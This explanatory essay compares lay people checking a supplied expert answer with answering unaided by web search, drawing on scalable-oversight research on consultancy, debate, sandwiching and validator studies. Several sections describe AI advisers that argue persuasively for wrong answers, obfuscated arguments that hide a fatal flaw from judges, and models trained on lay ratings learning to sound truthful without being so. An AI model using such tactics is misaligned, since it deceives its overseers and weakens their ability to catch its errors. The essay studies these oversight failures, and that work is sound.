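# Checking a Supplied Expert Answer Versus Answering Unaided With Search

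## The two tasks and why they are compared

A lay evaluator is someone without training in a question's field, however able otherwise, such as an engineer given a question about contract law. Researchers give lay evaluators two kinds of task on expert-level questions. In *answering unaided with search*, the evaluator produces an answer using an ordinary search engine, with no answer to start from and no AI assistance. In *checking*, the evaluator judges whether an answer supplied by someone else is right. The supplied answer usually comes with a rationale, the reasoning offered in support of it, and the evaluator may or may not have a search engine.

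Several kinds of people have to choose between the two tasks. Developers of AI systems pay people to rate model answers and then train the models on the ratings, often as preference comparisons, where the rater picks the better of two answers. Builders of test sets need to know whether their answer key is correct and whether a question requires expertise or can be answered with half an hour of searching. Someone without expertise who asks a chatbot about a lease or a diagnosis can accept the answer, check it, or search from scratch.

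### One contract-law question

An invented example shows how the tasks differ. On 1 March, a seller in Leeds writes to a buyer in Bristol, offering a printing press at a fixed price and asking for a reply by post. On 3 March, the seller posts a letter withdrawing the offer. On 4 March, the buyer, who doesn't know about the withdrawal, posts an acceptance. The withdrawal reaches the buyer on 5 March, and the acceptance reaches the seller on 6 March. Do they have a contract under English law? Answer A is yes and answer B is no.

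The right answer is A. Under the postal rule, an acceptance sent by post binds as soon as it is posted, but a withdrawal has no effect until it reaches the other side. The offer was still open on 4 March.

Anna, a lay evaluator, gets the question and a search engine. She has to work out that the problem is about offer and acceptance, find the postal rule, and notice that it covers only acceptances. If she misses the last step, she will apply the rule to both letters and choose B.

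Ben gets the same question, along with answer B and a rationale. The rationale is that a seller may withdraw an offer at any time before acceptance, that under the postal rule a letter takes effect when it is posted, and that the withdrawal was posted a day before the acceptance, so there was no offer left to accept. Ben must accept or reject the answer. The rationale's one error is applying the postal rule to withdrawals. If Ben looks up the postal rule, he will find that it exists and may become more confident in B.

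That search would have gone the same way if the supplied answer had been A, so it gives Ben no evidence about which answer is right. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) build a formal account of checking around this point in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. In their model, a check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing an error when there is one. Looking up whether withdrawals fall under the rule would qualify, but Ben has no particular reason to look that up.

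Suppose Ben accepts the supplied answer B, which is wrong, but would have found the correct answer A with only a search engine. This is over-reliance, which means following a wrong supplied answer when the person would have done better without it. If Ben would have chosen B anyway, the supplied answer did him no harm. We can't tell from his verdict alone which of these happened. This is one reason to compare the two tasks, since the results of people in Anna's position show roughly how people in Ben's would have done by themselves.

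Real studies use similar questions. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave lay people two-option questions in contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from the artificial language Lojban. Each question came with a long answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, and participants could research the answers online.

### What "easier" could mean

The case for checking rests on the idea that judging an answer is easier than producing one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes training AI systems on human judgments, and explicitly assumes that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". "Easier" here can mean less labour, less effort or fewer insights, or something closer to the notions of difficulty in computational complexity theory. The assumption is attractive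 because, if it holds, people can train a system to do things they could not do themselves.

In the same paper, Leike and colleagues conceded that the assumption fails when there are very few possible outcomes, as with yes-or-no questions. A bare "B" gives Ben nothing to examine, so he would have to answer the question himself, which is Anna's task. The researchers argued that the assumption holds again once the user also asks for an explanation, because evaluating an explanation is typically easier than producing one. On a two-option question, then, anything that makes Ben's task easier than Anna's has to come from the rationale.

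Whether it can do so depends on what evaluating an explanation involves. Ben can easily tell that the rationale for B is coherent, but he doesn't know the point of law that would show him one of its premises is false. The rationale also doesn't show him how the model reached its answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that a language model's explanation can be plausible without describing the process behind the output.

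Four years later, by then at OpenAI, Leike (2022) defended the principle in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* with examples from many fields. Most computer scientists believe that solutions to a large class of formal problems are far quicker to verify than to find. Spectators who could never play professionally can see who is winning. Buyers can compare smartphones they could not build. Four reviewers spend three hours each judging a machine-learning paper that took a thousand hours or more to produce. As exceptions, he listed forgeries, which are harder to spot than one's own name is to sign, and inputs that an adversary has built to mislead, which may be much harder to judge than ordinary ones.

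Ben lacks the advantages that evaluators have in most of the favourable examples. The spectator has a scoreboard, the buyer has the phone in hand, and the reviewers are researchers themselves. A lay evaluator of legal answers looks more like the buyers of nutritional supplements, another of Leike's cases. They have no laboratory, so they can only take the pills and see how they feel. Leike remarks that such markets often fill up with poor products.

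"Checking is easier" also runs together three claims that can be true or false separately:

- Checking takes less time than answering.
- Checking is more accurate, so that checkers end up with the right answer more often than people who search.
- Checking adds something beyond trusting the source.

One of these three claims can be false while the other two are true, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and lay people with a search engine answer 65 correctly. A checker who accepts every answer unread takes a few seconds per question and gets 90 right. This is faster and far more accurate than searching, but the checker has contributed nothing, because 90 is the deferral baseline, the accuracy that comes from accepting every answer. Now suppose another checker spends forty minutes on each question, longer than the searchers do, and rejects half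 of the wrong answers and none of the right ones. If each question has two options, rejecting a wrong answer amounts to choosing the right one, so this checker scores 95. This checker is slower than the searchers but more accurate than both the searchers and the deferral baseline.

Different people need different claims. A reader with a question about a lease mostly wants to be right, so if 90 and 65 are the real figures, taking the model's word is a reasonable policy. A developer needs the third claim, because ratings from someone who takes the model's word only repeat the model's own answers. A test-set builder who wants to show that a question takes expertise can't use checkers, because they have already seen an answer and the builder needs to know whether people can find it.

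### Advisers and judges

How the source came to argue for B affects what Ben can conclude from hearing the argument. Researchers who study AI oversight have names for the main arrangements. In each, a less informed judge listens to a better informed adviser, who can be a person or a model.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues to a judge for an assigned answer. That answer is correct half the time, and the judge can ask questions before deciding. On the contract question, a coin toss would determine whether the adviser argues for A or B. This makes the adviser much less trustworthy than most commercial models on most questions, which was deliberate, since Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of training on human ratings. The coin toss also makes blind trust easy to detect,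 because a judge who always believes the adviser will be right only half the time.

In *open consultancy*, the adviser argues for the answer it prefers. The term comes from Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024), which considered advisers trained to be as convincing as possible. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used a milder form, in which the model chooses its side but gets no special training in persuasion, and Recchia and colleagues mostly follow this version. Open consultancy is the arrangement closest to ordinary chatbot use. It also makes deference hardest to see, because a judge who believes everything the adviser says scores exactly as well as the adviser does.

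*Debate* uses two advisers, who argue for opposing answers before the judge. In the contract example, the adviser for A would have a strong incentive to point out that the postal rule applies only to acceptances, which is the fact Ben needed. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. Michael and colleagues restate that the proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. If Ben would need legal training to follow the rebuttal of a one-sentence wrong argument, a second adviser may not help him much.

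### Sandwiching

Testing whether lay people can judge answers they could not have produced requires someone who knows the right answers. But researchers worry most about the case where a model has surpassed the best experts, so nobody knows the right answers. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a way to study that case before it arises, called sandwiching.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the design. Researchers pick a task on which a model can do better than typical lay people but worse than experts. Lay participants then try to get reliable performance out of the model by training it, questioning it, or using whatever other method is being tested, until they are satisfied that they have succeeded. They may not use any help from experts, including anything experts have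 already written. Experts take part only at the end, when they score the outcome. If the method has fallen short, the researchers change it and repeat the cycle.

Bowman and colleagues take up Cotra's example of medical advice. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any clinician could read, along with much outdated research and uninformed talk from social media. The challenge is for a group of people with no medical training to get it to give only sound advice, without consulting a clinician or a medical text. They have a capable system but no straightforward way to be sure that any particular decision they make is correct. Everyone would be in that position with a model that outperformed all the experts. In the experiment, though, doctors can find the mistakes afterwards, before any patient acts on them.

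Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design for their own study. Participants could only converse with a fixed model, not retrain it, and the answer key of an existing multiple-choice test replaced the experts. Anna and Ben's question would fit that version.

Allowing search relaxes the strict rules further, since Anna and Ben both read pages that lawyers wrote, which those rules forbid. This isn't a problem for someone with a real lease to worry about, who would be silly to ignore those pages. But it limits what we can learn from a study with search about supervising models that have surpassed the experts, because the web may have no page that answers the questions that matter there.

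### Models that know more than their raters

Checking becomes a bigger problem as models improve, and harder questions are only part of the reason. Michael and colleagues explain that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training on their ratings produces models that merely sound truthful. A contract lawyer would immediately reject the rationale for B, and a model trained on that lawyer's ratings would learn to stop producing it, but Ben's ratings could reward it.

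As models take on harder material, more raters are in Ben's position, unless developers can keep finding and paying specialists. Michael and colleagues expect subtle errors and selective use of evidence to become harder to spot as models grow more capable. Recchia and colleagues worry that merely knowing a model is usually right could bias evaluators enough to make oversight less effective, and they think even highly trained judges might be prone to this.

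In mathematics, specialists already face this problem. In October 2026 OpenAI released AI-written results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 42 per cent came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Within days there were three withdrawals and 14 repairs, which they consider normal for frontier research. Where there is no Lean proof, a person has to judge the argument, and sometimes even people who know the problem well cannot. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

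Like Ben, these readers are checking a supplied answer and a rationale that they could not have written. Anna's task, answering unaided with search, is of little use to them because the problems were open until the release, so there was no settled answer to find by searching.

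## Judging in advance whether an answer will be easy to check

An answer can be hard to check even when it comes with a rationale, as some readers of OpenAI's manuscripts found. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that measures how much work problems take, defines exactly what makes an answer easy to check, and much of the optimism about checking comes from that field. Few lay questions fit the definition, but the ways in which a question departs from it help predict how hard its answer will be to check.

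### A problem with a certificate

Suppose Anna and Ben each need to know whether 8,633 has a divisor between 2 and 90. Anna, answering from scratch, can try the prime numbers in order. The first 23 leave a remainder, and the 24th, 89, divides it exactly. Ben receives the answer "yes, because 89 × 97 = 8,633" and checks it with one multiplication (8,900 − 267 = 8,633). If the supplier had offered 83 × 104 instead, Ben would have got 8,632 and rejected the answer. He needs no number theory, and his opinion of the supplier doesn't matter.

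The gap widens as the numbers grow. Adding two digits to the number being factored makes the range of possible divisors about ten times as large but adds very little work to the multiplication. Nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to factor the product of two large primes, and much of the encryption on the internet depends on that difficulty.

Complexity theorists call the divisor a *certificate*. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class *NP* if a single fast procedure can check its certificates. When the answer to a question is yes, there must be a short certificate that the procedure accepts, and when the answer is no, the procedure must reject every proposed certificate. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The class *P* contains the problems that a fast procedure can solve without a certificate. Leike's example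 from computer science amounts to the belief that NP contains problems outside P, which nobody has proved.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses these classes as an analogy for training AI, comparing P to tasks that people can demonstrate and NP to tasks that people can't do but can judge. The paper treats the judge as a fast procedure, H, that outputs yes or no. Without help, the judge can settle a question q only if H(q) is correct. An AI system can help by finding an x for the judge to check, which lets the judge settle any question whose answer is yes exactly when H(q, x) outputs yes for some x.

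The definition of NP doesn't require certificates for "no" answers. If nobody offers Ben a divisor, there may not be one, or nobody may have looked hard enough.

### What a rationale lacks

The rationale Ben is checking on the printing-press contract is a poor certificate because he has no fixed procedure for reaching a verdict from the text. He must decide which sentences to look up and when to stop, and another careful checker might pick different ones.

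Ben and the supplier also have no agreed premises. Everyone accepts the rules of multiplication, but Ben can't tell whether lawyers accept that a withdrawal takes effect when it is posted. To find out, he needs another source and some reason to trust it.

Most importantly, Ben has no guarantee that a wrong answer will fail his checks. Multiplication exposes any false divisor, but the rationale for B passes every check he would think to make.

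Psychologists who study group problem-solving have a looser standard that suits lay people better. In 1986 Laughlin and Ellis described the conditions under which a group member with the right answer to a mathematics problem can convince members who don't have it. The group must share a system of concepts, such as algebra, and have enough information to settle the answer within it. The members without the answer must know the system well enough to recognise the answer when someone proposes it. The member who has it needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

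Ben doesn't know enough contract law to recognise the right answer, but a good adviser could fix that in a minute by showing him the rule on withdrawals in a textbook. The harder problem is that these conditions concern right answers. A group can meet all of them and still be misled by a skilled member who "demonstrates" a wrong one, as Ben is by the rationale for B.

### Proofs that a computer can check

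Unlike Ben's rationale, a proof in Lean can be checked by a small program that applies fixed rules to every step. The result doesn't depend on whether the author was a professor or a language model, or on whether anyone understands the proof.

*Trusting the Verifier*, notes from a project that maintains test problems for theorem-proving software (TPTP), calls a verifier complete if it finds every fault and sound if it finds only faults. The notes rank completeness higher, presumably because a false alarm creates some work while a missed fault lets a false theorem be accepted. They also recommend relying on a deliberately weak program, because one that justifies only small steps is easier to trust.

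OpenAI's release contained 722 manuscripts, and only some of the results had a complete Lean proof. A mathematician can check those results by running the Lean checker and reading only the formal statement of the theorem to make sure it matches the paper's claim. Reading the statement still takes expertise, because an error in one definition can turn a famous conjecture into a statement that is trivial to prove. A lay person could confirm that the checker accepted the file but couldn't tell what the file proves.

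An unformalised proof still needs a reader who can find its mistakes. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran an AI checking system on 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in an area of mathematics. The system found mistakes in all 11 that OpenAI's internal models had overlooked, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions still held after the papers were revised. A lay reader who heard only that a preprint contained a mistake could not tell whether its main conclusion still held, and might well reject a correct theorem.

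### Finding one flaw and finding none

A claim that a proof has a flaw is usually easier to check than a claim that it has none. In the terms used for 8,633, the flaw is the certificate, since one bad step shows that the proof needs repair. A claim that the proof has no flaw usually comes with nothing but the proof itself, and the checker has to go through all of it because any unchecked step could be wrong.

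In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk on using AI to help people evaluate AI, Leike gives software bugs as an example. People are bad at finding them, but if a second model identifies the input that triggers a bug and the line where the code goes wrong, a programmer can confirm the bug fairly easily.

Nie and colleagues measured this gap by giving solutions to research-level mathematics problems to gpt-oss-120b, a language model they chose because it was relatively weak. When the model judged whole solutions, it ranked the invalid one as more suspect in 68 per cent of pairs containing one valid and one invalid solution. When it judged one proposed error at a time, it distinguished errors that invalidated a solution from minor or imaginary ones in 90 per cent of pairs. The difference is large, though the comparison is loose because the two figures cover different items.

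A checker still has to propose possible errors before it can judge them. The complete system, which did both, rejected 58 per cent of the invalid research-level solutions while wrongly rejecting no more than 5 per cent of the valid ones. Having the model vote repeatedly on whole solutions caught 36 per cent of the invalid ones. The complete system is a good improvement, but it still let through 42 per cent of the invalid solutions.

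How much a checker learns from finding no flaws depends on how many flaws they would miss. Suppose that 20 of every 100 supplied answers are wrong. Ben notices the error in one wrong answer out of five and never objects to a right one, so he rejects 4 answers and accepts 96, of which 80 are right. His approval therefore raises the chance that an answer is right from 80 per cent to only 83 per cent. A contract lawyer who notices nine errors in ten would accept 82 answers, and nearly 98 per cent of those would be right.

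If a checker never objects to right answers, finding no error multiplies the odds that the answer is right by one divided by the share of errors the checker misses. This multiplier is 1.25 for Ben and 10 for the lawyer. Real lay checkers do worse because they also object to right answers. For example, under the postal rule the seller is bound on 4 March, two days before hearing from the buyer, and many sensible people would take that for a mistake.

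The share of errors a checker misses is therefore worth measuring. In his talk, Leike suggests taking real answers, introducing a flaw into some of them, and showing each evaluator either the original or the flawed version. Realistic flaws are hard to plant, and Leike conceded that those in one of his team's earlier experiments may have been too easy to find.

### Letting an opponent look for the flaw

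In a debate, an opponent who has a reason to find flaws in an answer searches for them. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. Suppose a debater claims to know how many primes there are below a million. Counting them is too much work for the judge, so the debater also states how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one of these two counts must be wrong too, and the opponent points to it. The debater splits that half again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge, who has only done some addition so far, checks whether that number is prime.

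Irving and colleagues showed that a fast judge can settle any problem in *PSPACE* if the debate has enough rounds and the debaters play perfectly. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes all of NP. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge always gets the last small question right.

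Irving and colleagues were unsure how closely people fit this picture of a judge. They imagined a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. One debater says Lemma 23.8 is the first mistake, and the argument narrows to a single inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints". A judge who has never seen either term might still see that the conclusion follows from premises both sides accept. They expected this to leave readers uneasy, and wondered whether a debater could slip in a statement that looked logical but wasn't. They also worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. They thought debate would work with judges above some threshold of ability, but that experiments were needed to find out whether people are above it.

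Debate then ran into a problem that had little to do with the judge. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. They called these *obfuscated arguments* and gave a simplified example using RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, because there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater can learn from a fast test that the number does have factors, so one of the two claims must be false. But identifying the false claim would require finding a factor, which nobody knows how to do. Splitting the claims into smaller and smaller ranges doesn't help the honest debater, and almost every piece the judge inspects turns out to be correct.

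Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would fool anyone, because a judge might learn that proving a number composite is much easier than factoring it. They worried more about the physics questions their human debaters had argued over. For every one of those, it seemed possible to construct a dishonest argument that looked just like an honest one. A debater could pick a relevant claim that would be true about half the time if the answer were wrong, argue for it, and repeat. Honest arguments were also long. One had about 30 parts with less than half of it written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent sure of a final claim for the honest side to win.

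Barnes and Christiano traced the problem to how experts know things. Experts can justifiably be 90 per cent confident in their answers to many questions, but they could write out an argument that strong, in steps a lay person can verify, for far fewer. Their confidence in the rest depends on concepts and instincts that come from experience.

In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman distinguished two ways a novice can assess an expert's claim. The novice can follow the expert's argument and accept the conclusion because the premises support it, or judge the expert by outward signs: how well they handle objections, whether other experts agree, their credentials, their interests and their track record. When no argument exists that a novice can follow, only the outward signs remain. Most of these are weak evidence about a language model, which writes equally smoothly whether it is right or wrong.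 Its track record is still informative, but relying on it means deferring to the model instead of checking the answer.

The 2018 result on debate assumed that the honest debater could carry out an exponential number of steps. To avoid this requirement, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed a version in which the honest side needs only a manageable number of steps, but the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge.

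*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes the need to write everything out by changing what the opponent does. A prover breaks the main claim into smaller ones. The opponent, called the estimator, gives a probability for each smaller claim instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks one of these probabilities, says whether it is too high or too low, and defends that smaller claim in the next round.

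Suppose one of ten smaller claims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 10 per cent chance of being false. The prover knows no better, so it can gain very little by disputing any of these estimates, and therefore almost nothing by making an obfuscated argument. The estimator needs only somewhat more computing power than the prover to achieve this.

However, some correct arguments also lose. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if the argument is *stable*, which means that small changes in the chance of each smaller claim being true have only a small effect on the conclusion. Formally, if each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number that should be small. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that a majority do.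 Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ is 4, however many studies there are. For an argument with 300 steps that all have to be right, ρ is 300, so a 1 per cent doubt about each step could leave the conclusion with no support. The method rejects a true claim if every way of breaking it up is unstable.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also model human judgment as an oracle, meaning they assume the judge answers small questions correctly. Their theory shows how to reduce large questions to small ones, but Ben's question is already small. It depends only on when a withdrawal takes effect, and he doesn't know the answer. The paper is also an example of how hard proofs are to check. Three of the authors later found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The definition of stability had caused the error.

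### Is checking generally easier?

Leike thinks answers are generally easier to evaluate than to produce. In his talk he adds encryption to his list of exceptions, since encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, but he asks whether there are any exceptions among the tasks we care about. He argues that AI safety research itself is easier to evaluate than to produce. Paul Christiano takes a similar view, citing ordinary experience with delegation.

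John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks this intuition comes from a biased sample. NP is by definition the class of problems whose answers are easy to check, so examples from it make checking look easy. In his counterexample, anyone who can program can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether any given program will stop. People also tend to delegate work they can check, which biases everyday experience in the same way.

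Christiano answers that a customer can send back any program that doesn't obviously stop and ask for a clearer one. This works well for borderline cases, but less well when the supplier benefits from getting bad work accepted, because a program that looks obviously fine may then contain a trick. Christiano would have a second AI system look for the trick, and expects that people could confirm it once they had seen it. He asks for an example of a security hole that someone has found but can't demonstrate to others.

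Wentworth responds that we would rarely notice such examples even if they were common, since by assumption nobody can easily confirm them. He also points to jury trials, where jurors still make mistakes after one lawyer exposes the weakness in another's case. For lay checkers, the jury example seems the stronger point, since jurors are lay people too, whereas confirming a bug takes a programmer.

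Part of the disagreement comes from treating "easier than answering" as if it meant "easy". Suppose a lay person would need two years of study to answer a question in surgery and six months to check a supplied answer. Checking would take a quarter of the time, but someone with only an afternoon still couldn't do it. A company deciding whether to delegate research may only need to know that checking is easier than answering, while anyone planning to hire lay checkers needs checking to be easy enough for those people to do in the time available.

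When a question has one right answer, checking in theory takes Ben at most a little more effort than answering takes Anna, because he can ignore the supplied answer, do her task and compare the results. In practice, this holds only if he can work as though he hadn't seen the answer. The argument fails when many different answers are acceptable, because an essay that differs from Ben's own may be just as good.

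In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei more usefully sorts tasks by the gap between the work of doing them and the work of checking them. At one end are tasks that are much easier to check than to do, such as solving a sudoku or writing the code behind a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years but which anyone can quickly see is working. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. At the other end, checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a scientific hypothesis that someone thinks of in a minute may take years to test. A long rationale is similar to the essay, so checking it may also take longer than writing it.

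Wei also observes that preparation can make a task easier to check. An answer key turns a hard competition problem into a comparison of two numbers, and a set of tests does much the same for code. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI systems on it. He considers a task easy to verify when it has an agreed right answer, a check takes seconds, many answers can be checked at once, and the verdict tracks real quality closely and can rank good answers above those that are only better than nothing. Lay judgments of expert answers often don't track quality closely, and paying more checkers doesn't help much if they all miss the same errors.

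### Language models as checkers

Experiments with language models are useful for finding which features of a task make checking harder, because researchers can test far more combinations than they could with people. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers to some 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but the patterns are still informative.

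Checkers were much more likely to catch errors by weak models than by strong ones. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, rejected 68 per cent of the wrong mathematics solutions by a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 per cent of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models contradicted themselves, which made their errors easier to notice, while strong models tended to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it, so their wrong solutions seemed plausible. The rationale for B also reasons consistently from an early mistake.

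On harder problems the checkers accepted fewer of the right answers, but how often they caught wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the checkers often worked out their own solution, which is in effect Anna's task, and compared it with the supplied one. Their own solution was more likely to be wrong on a hard problem, so they more often rejected a right answer because it disagreed with theirs.

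A more capable checker helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy averaged over right and wrong answers levelled off at around 65 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. People may not show the same patterns, but a person with a search engine who tests an answer by trying to reproduce it would have the same trouble.

### Questions to ask before using lay checkers

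The theory and the experiments with models suggest some questions to work through before giving a task to lay checkers:

- Is there a calculation, test or authoritative page that would give every checker the same verdict?
- Do the checkers know the concepts well enough to recognise a right answer, or could an adviser teach them in the time available?
- Will anyone point out specific flaws, or must the checkers find them unaided?
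- What share of this source's real errors would these checkers notice? A trial with realistic planted errors gives a rough figure.
- Does the conclusion depend on every step of a long chain, or would it survive a few mistakes?
- How easily could a wrong answer pass the same check, given how capable the source is and what it gains from approval?

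## Measuring what lay people can answer with search alone

Builders of test sets find out how people in Anna's position do on a set of questions by using *validators*, people who try to answer questions they did not write. A validator independently reaching the reference answer, the one in the answer key, is some evidence that the key is right. If able lay people search for a long time and still fail, the question probably requires more than searching.

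Three studies from 2026 show how researchers measure this. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) timed people on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 hard web-search questions that OpenAI released in 2025, and on a newer set of the same kind. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) built and tested *K-BrowseComp*, a Korean counterpart to BrowseComp. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave questions about laboratory biology to people without training in it. The participants had language models for some questions and only the internet for others. Only the internet-only answers are comparable to Anna's.

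### Choices in setting up a validator study

Validators should be capable people who lack the training that the question supposedly needs. If they are poor at searching, every question will seem to need an expert. The ten people who took the written biology tests had mostly studied subjects like English, film, communications and psychology. The LiveBrowseComp team wanted question writers who knew what a hard search felt like, so they hired graduates with data annotation experience, gave each ten BrowseComp questions, and kept those who solved at least two.

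A screening test like that favours people who are better at solving the questions. Someone who can solve 30 per cent of them would pass about 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent for someone who can solve 10 per cent. A builder who screens validators this way will therefore get a higher solve rate than ordinary recruits would, so the screening rule should be reported with the solve rate.

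The time limit matters just as much. Lee and colleagues stopped each attempt at 30 minutes. In 44 of their 60 attempts, the person used the full half hour and submitted nothing, and we don't know how many would have found an answer in an hour. In the LiveBrowseComp study, people had to try for at least two hours before giving up. Zhang and colleagues allowed 90 minutes per question on most of their written tests and asked for a best guess and a confidence rating every 30 minutes. People could stop early if they had made no real progress since their last guess. Without a language model, their scores hardly changed over time, which suggests that they lacked knowledge more than time. Regular guesses take almost no effort to collect, and a builder who is unsure about the limit should probably ask for them.

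Paying extra for correct answers makes people try harder, but it also gives them a reason to secretly ask a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues paid by the hour with no bonus, and argued that most of their participants therefore had little or no reason to cheat. But with flat pay, someone can sit through two hours without trying very hard. The LiveBrowseComp annotators earned about $9.60 an hour, so each abandoned question cost at least $19, whether or not the annotator had searched properly. A bonus makes most sense when researchers can see the participant's screen. It may also need a small penalty for wrong answers, or people will submit guesses they don't believe.

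Lee and colleagues let people use any conventional search engine and any public web page. For expert-level questions, that rule can be too strict, since the relevant textbook or journal may be behind a paywall and a lay person may fail only because they can't get access. It can also be too loose. In the biology study, a few participants found questions from two public test sets posted online in full. The researchers stopped collecting data early on one set. On the other, where people could find very few of the questions, the researchers asked participants not to look at the answers.

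A rule against chatbots isn't enough to keep AI out, because search engines now show AI-written answers above the ordinary results. Zhang and colleagues had people search in Google's "Web" tab, which leaves those answers out. Their platform recorded every request to its language models, but they conceded that they couldn't rule out AI use elsewhere. Even a little cheating can substantially raise the human score. In the Korean study, GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, answered 26 of the 60 questions correctly, against 9 for the people. If the people had secretly passed a quarter of the questions to it, their score would have risen from 15 per cent to about 22 per cent.

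The builder also has to decide how to score people who give up. Lee and colleagues counted a blank as zero. Their participants gave 9 right answers and 7 wrong ones and left 44 questions blank, so they were right on 15 per cent of all questions but on 56 per cent of those they answered. The first figure is the chance that someone with half an hour finds the right answer, and the second is the chance that an answer they give is right. Comparing searchers with checkers, who must always accept or reject, is fairer if searchers must also give a best guess. If blanks score zero on a two-option question, a searcher who gives up scores lower on average than someone who tosses a coin. Forced guesses still need a correction for luck.

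### How validators did

BrowseComp's question writers tried to make the answers hard to find and easy to confirm. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), they kept the answers short and made sure that another person could not answer correctly within ten minutes. They also confirmed that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research, a system that searches the web at length, could not solve the questions. Writers of such questions usually start from a fact they have already found and describe it through clues that are hard to search for.

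One of the Korean questions asks for a song that is the fourth track on a 2025 album, has a five-character title, and contains the word for "it's okay" seven times in its lyrics. Anna would have to go through a year's worth of albums. If someone tells Ben that the answer is "Convenience Store Girl", he can look up the track list and count how many times the word appears in the lyrics. He can then tell whether the song fits the clues, but not whether another song fits them too.

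The main results, all without AI help, were as follows.

| Study | Questions | Validators | Time per question | Right answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *LiveBrowseComp* | BrowseComp | Annotators who had not written the new questions | At least 2 hours before giving up | 30% |
| *LiveBrowseComp* | The new set | The same people | At least 2 hours before giving up | 31% |
| Lee and colleagues | Korean, written by people | Four native Korean speakers | Up to 30 minutes | 1 of 30 |
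| Lee and colleagues | Korean, written by an AI agent | The same people | Up to 30 minutes | 8 of 30 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Virology troubleshooting | Ten people without biology training | Up to 90 minutes | 5.1% (experts 22.2%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Laboratory work with human pathogens | The same people | Up to 90 minutes | 10.4% (experts 31.0%) |

On BrowseComp, experienced annotators with plenty of time failed on about 70 per cent of the questions. This failure rate is weak evidence about expertise, because a BrowseComp question mostly takes patience, and someone who reaches the right page can usually read the answer off it. By contrast, Anna might find a page on the postal rule within a minute and still misapply the rule.

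The Korean scores are imprecise. Nine right out of 60 is compatible with a true rate of about 8 to 26 per cent, and with only four people, one good searcher could shift the result. Lee and colleagues kept an AI-written question only if two AI models had failed to answer it, yet people did better on those questions than on the human-written ones. The researchers warn that the sample is too small to rank the two sets, but someone building a question set can't assume that questions AI models fail will also be hard for people.

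The biology results are the most relevant to expert-level questions. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. The lay people had at least three times as long, but correctly answered only about a quarter as many virology questions as the experts and a third as many pathogen questions. It's hard to explain this gap by effort or time.

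Everyone's scores were low partly because of the format. Each question listed between 4 and 10 statements, and people had to pick out exactly the true ones. Blind guessing succeeds once in 16 times with 4 statements and once in 1,024 with 10, so a score of 5 per cent on these questions isn't comparable to 65 per cent on questions with two options. People also judged their own answers poorly. Across the whole study, participants without a language model averaged only about 35 per cent on answers they had called certain.

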